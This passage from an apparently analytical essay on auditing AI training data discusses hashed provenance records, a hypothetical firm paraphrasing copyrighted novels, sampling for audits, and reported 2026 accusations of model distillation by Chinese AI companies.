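The main reply to all these problems is to record where transformed data came from. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of the data and testing the model that generated them. Banerjee and Aarne's tamper-proof record already includes the name of the model that wrote any AI-generated text. A fuller entry could take this form:

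entry = H( H(source) ∥ H(program) ∥ H(model) ∥ seed ∥ H(output) )

The source is the text before the change, the program includes the instructions to the model, and the seed fixes any random choices. With access to all five parts, an auditor can repeat the transformation and check that it gives the same output. Like re-training, this requires exactly repeatable arithmetic, but it takes far less computation.

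If Tarn paraphrased the novels and kept honest entries, the novels would appear as sources. The publisher could then find them with an ordinary search for shared word sequences, without comparing meanings. If Tarn instead named a harmless book as the source, re-running the declared program on that book would not produce the recorded output, which would reveal the false entry.

At 1,000 tokens per document, the rewritten novels would fill about 3,900 of Tarn's ten million documents. An auditor would need to check about 7,700 randomly sampled documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those 3,900. Regenerating that much text takes very little compute compared with re-running training steps.

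The auditor also has to check the models that wrote the data for hidden traits and find out what they were trained on. If an older model was trained on the novels, it could reproduce their content from memory, and the entry would list only a prompt as the source. Each older model therefore needs a record of its own training data, as does any model that generated data for it.

### Outputs from a rival's model

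A current dispute shows how difficult this would be between competitors. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

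If both sides agreed to an audit, an American lab that had kept its model's answers could search a Chinese lab's dataset for them inside an enclave. A long verbatim match would be good evidence that the text came from the American model, but it would not show how the Chinese lab got it, because people post such answers online and any crawler may collect them. If the Chinese lab had reworded the answers, the search might find nothing.

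A complete record would list the American model as the source. But a lab that had broken the terms of service would have little reason to record that, and the auditor could not repeat the generation without the American model's weights. The American lab could run the check itself, but would then be both the accuser and the main witness. Subliminal traits would help little, since the two labs' models usually have different starting points.

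### Changes made before the first record

A record can only describe what happened after recording began. Suppose a supplier rewrites the thirty novels and sells them to Tarn as original fiction. Tarn honestly records the purchase, with the supplier's name, the date and the correct hashes. Every later step passes verification, and the auditor has no earlier text to search. The same gap arises if a Tarn employee rewrites the novels on a private laptop and enters them as new work.

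The auditor can ask suppliers to keep the same kind of record. This would trace documents further back, but somebody would still have to vouch for a human author's draft, because there is no program to re-run. The auditor could also concentrate the more demanding comparisons of meaning on documents with no recorded source. If Tarn has 100,000 of these among its ten million, reading them closely becomes much more practical. The auditor might find a thriller with the same plot as one of the publisher's, and would then need the supplier's drafts, correspondence or testimony to find out whether it was a copy.
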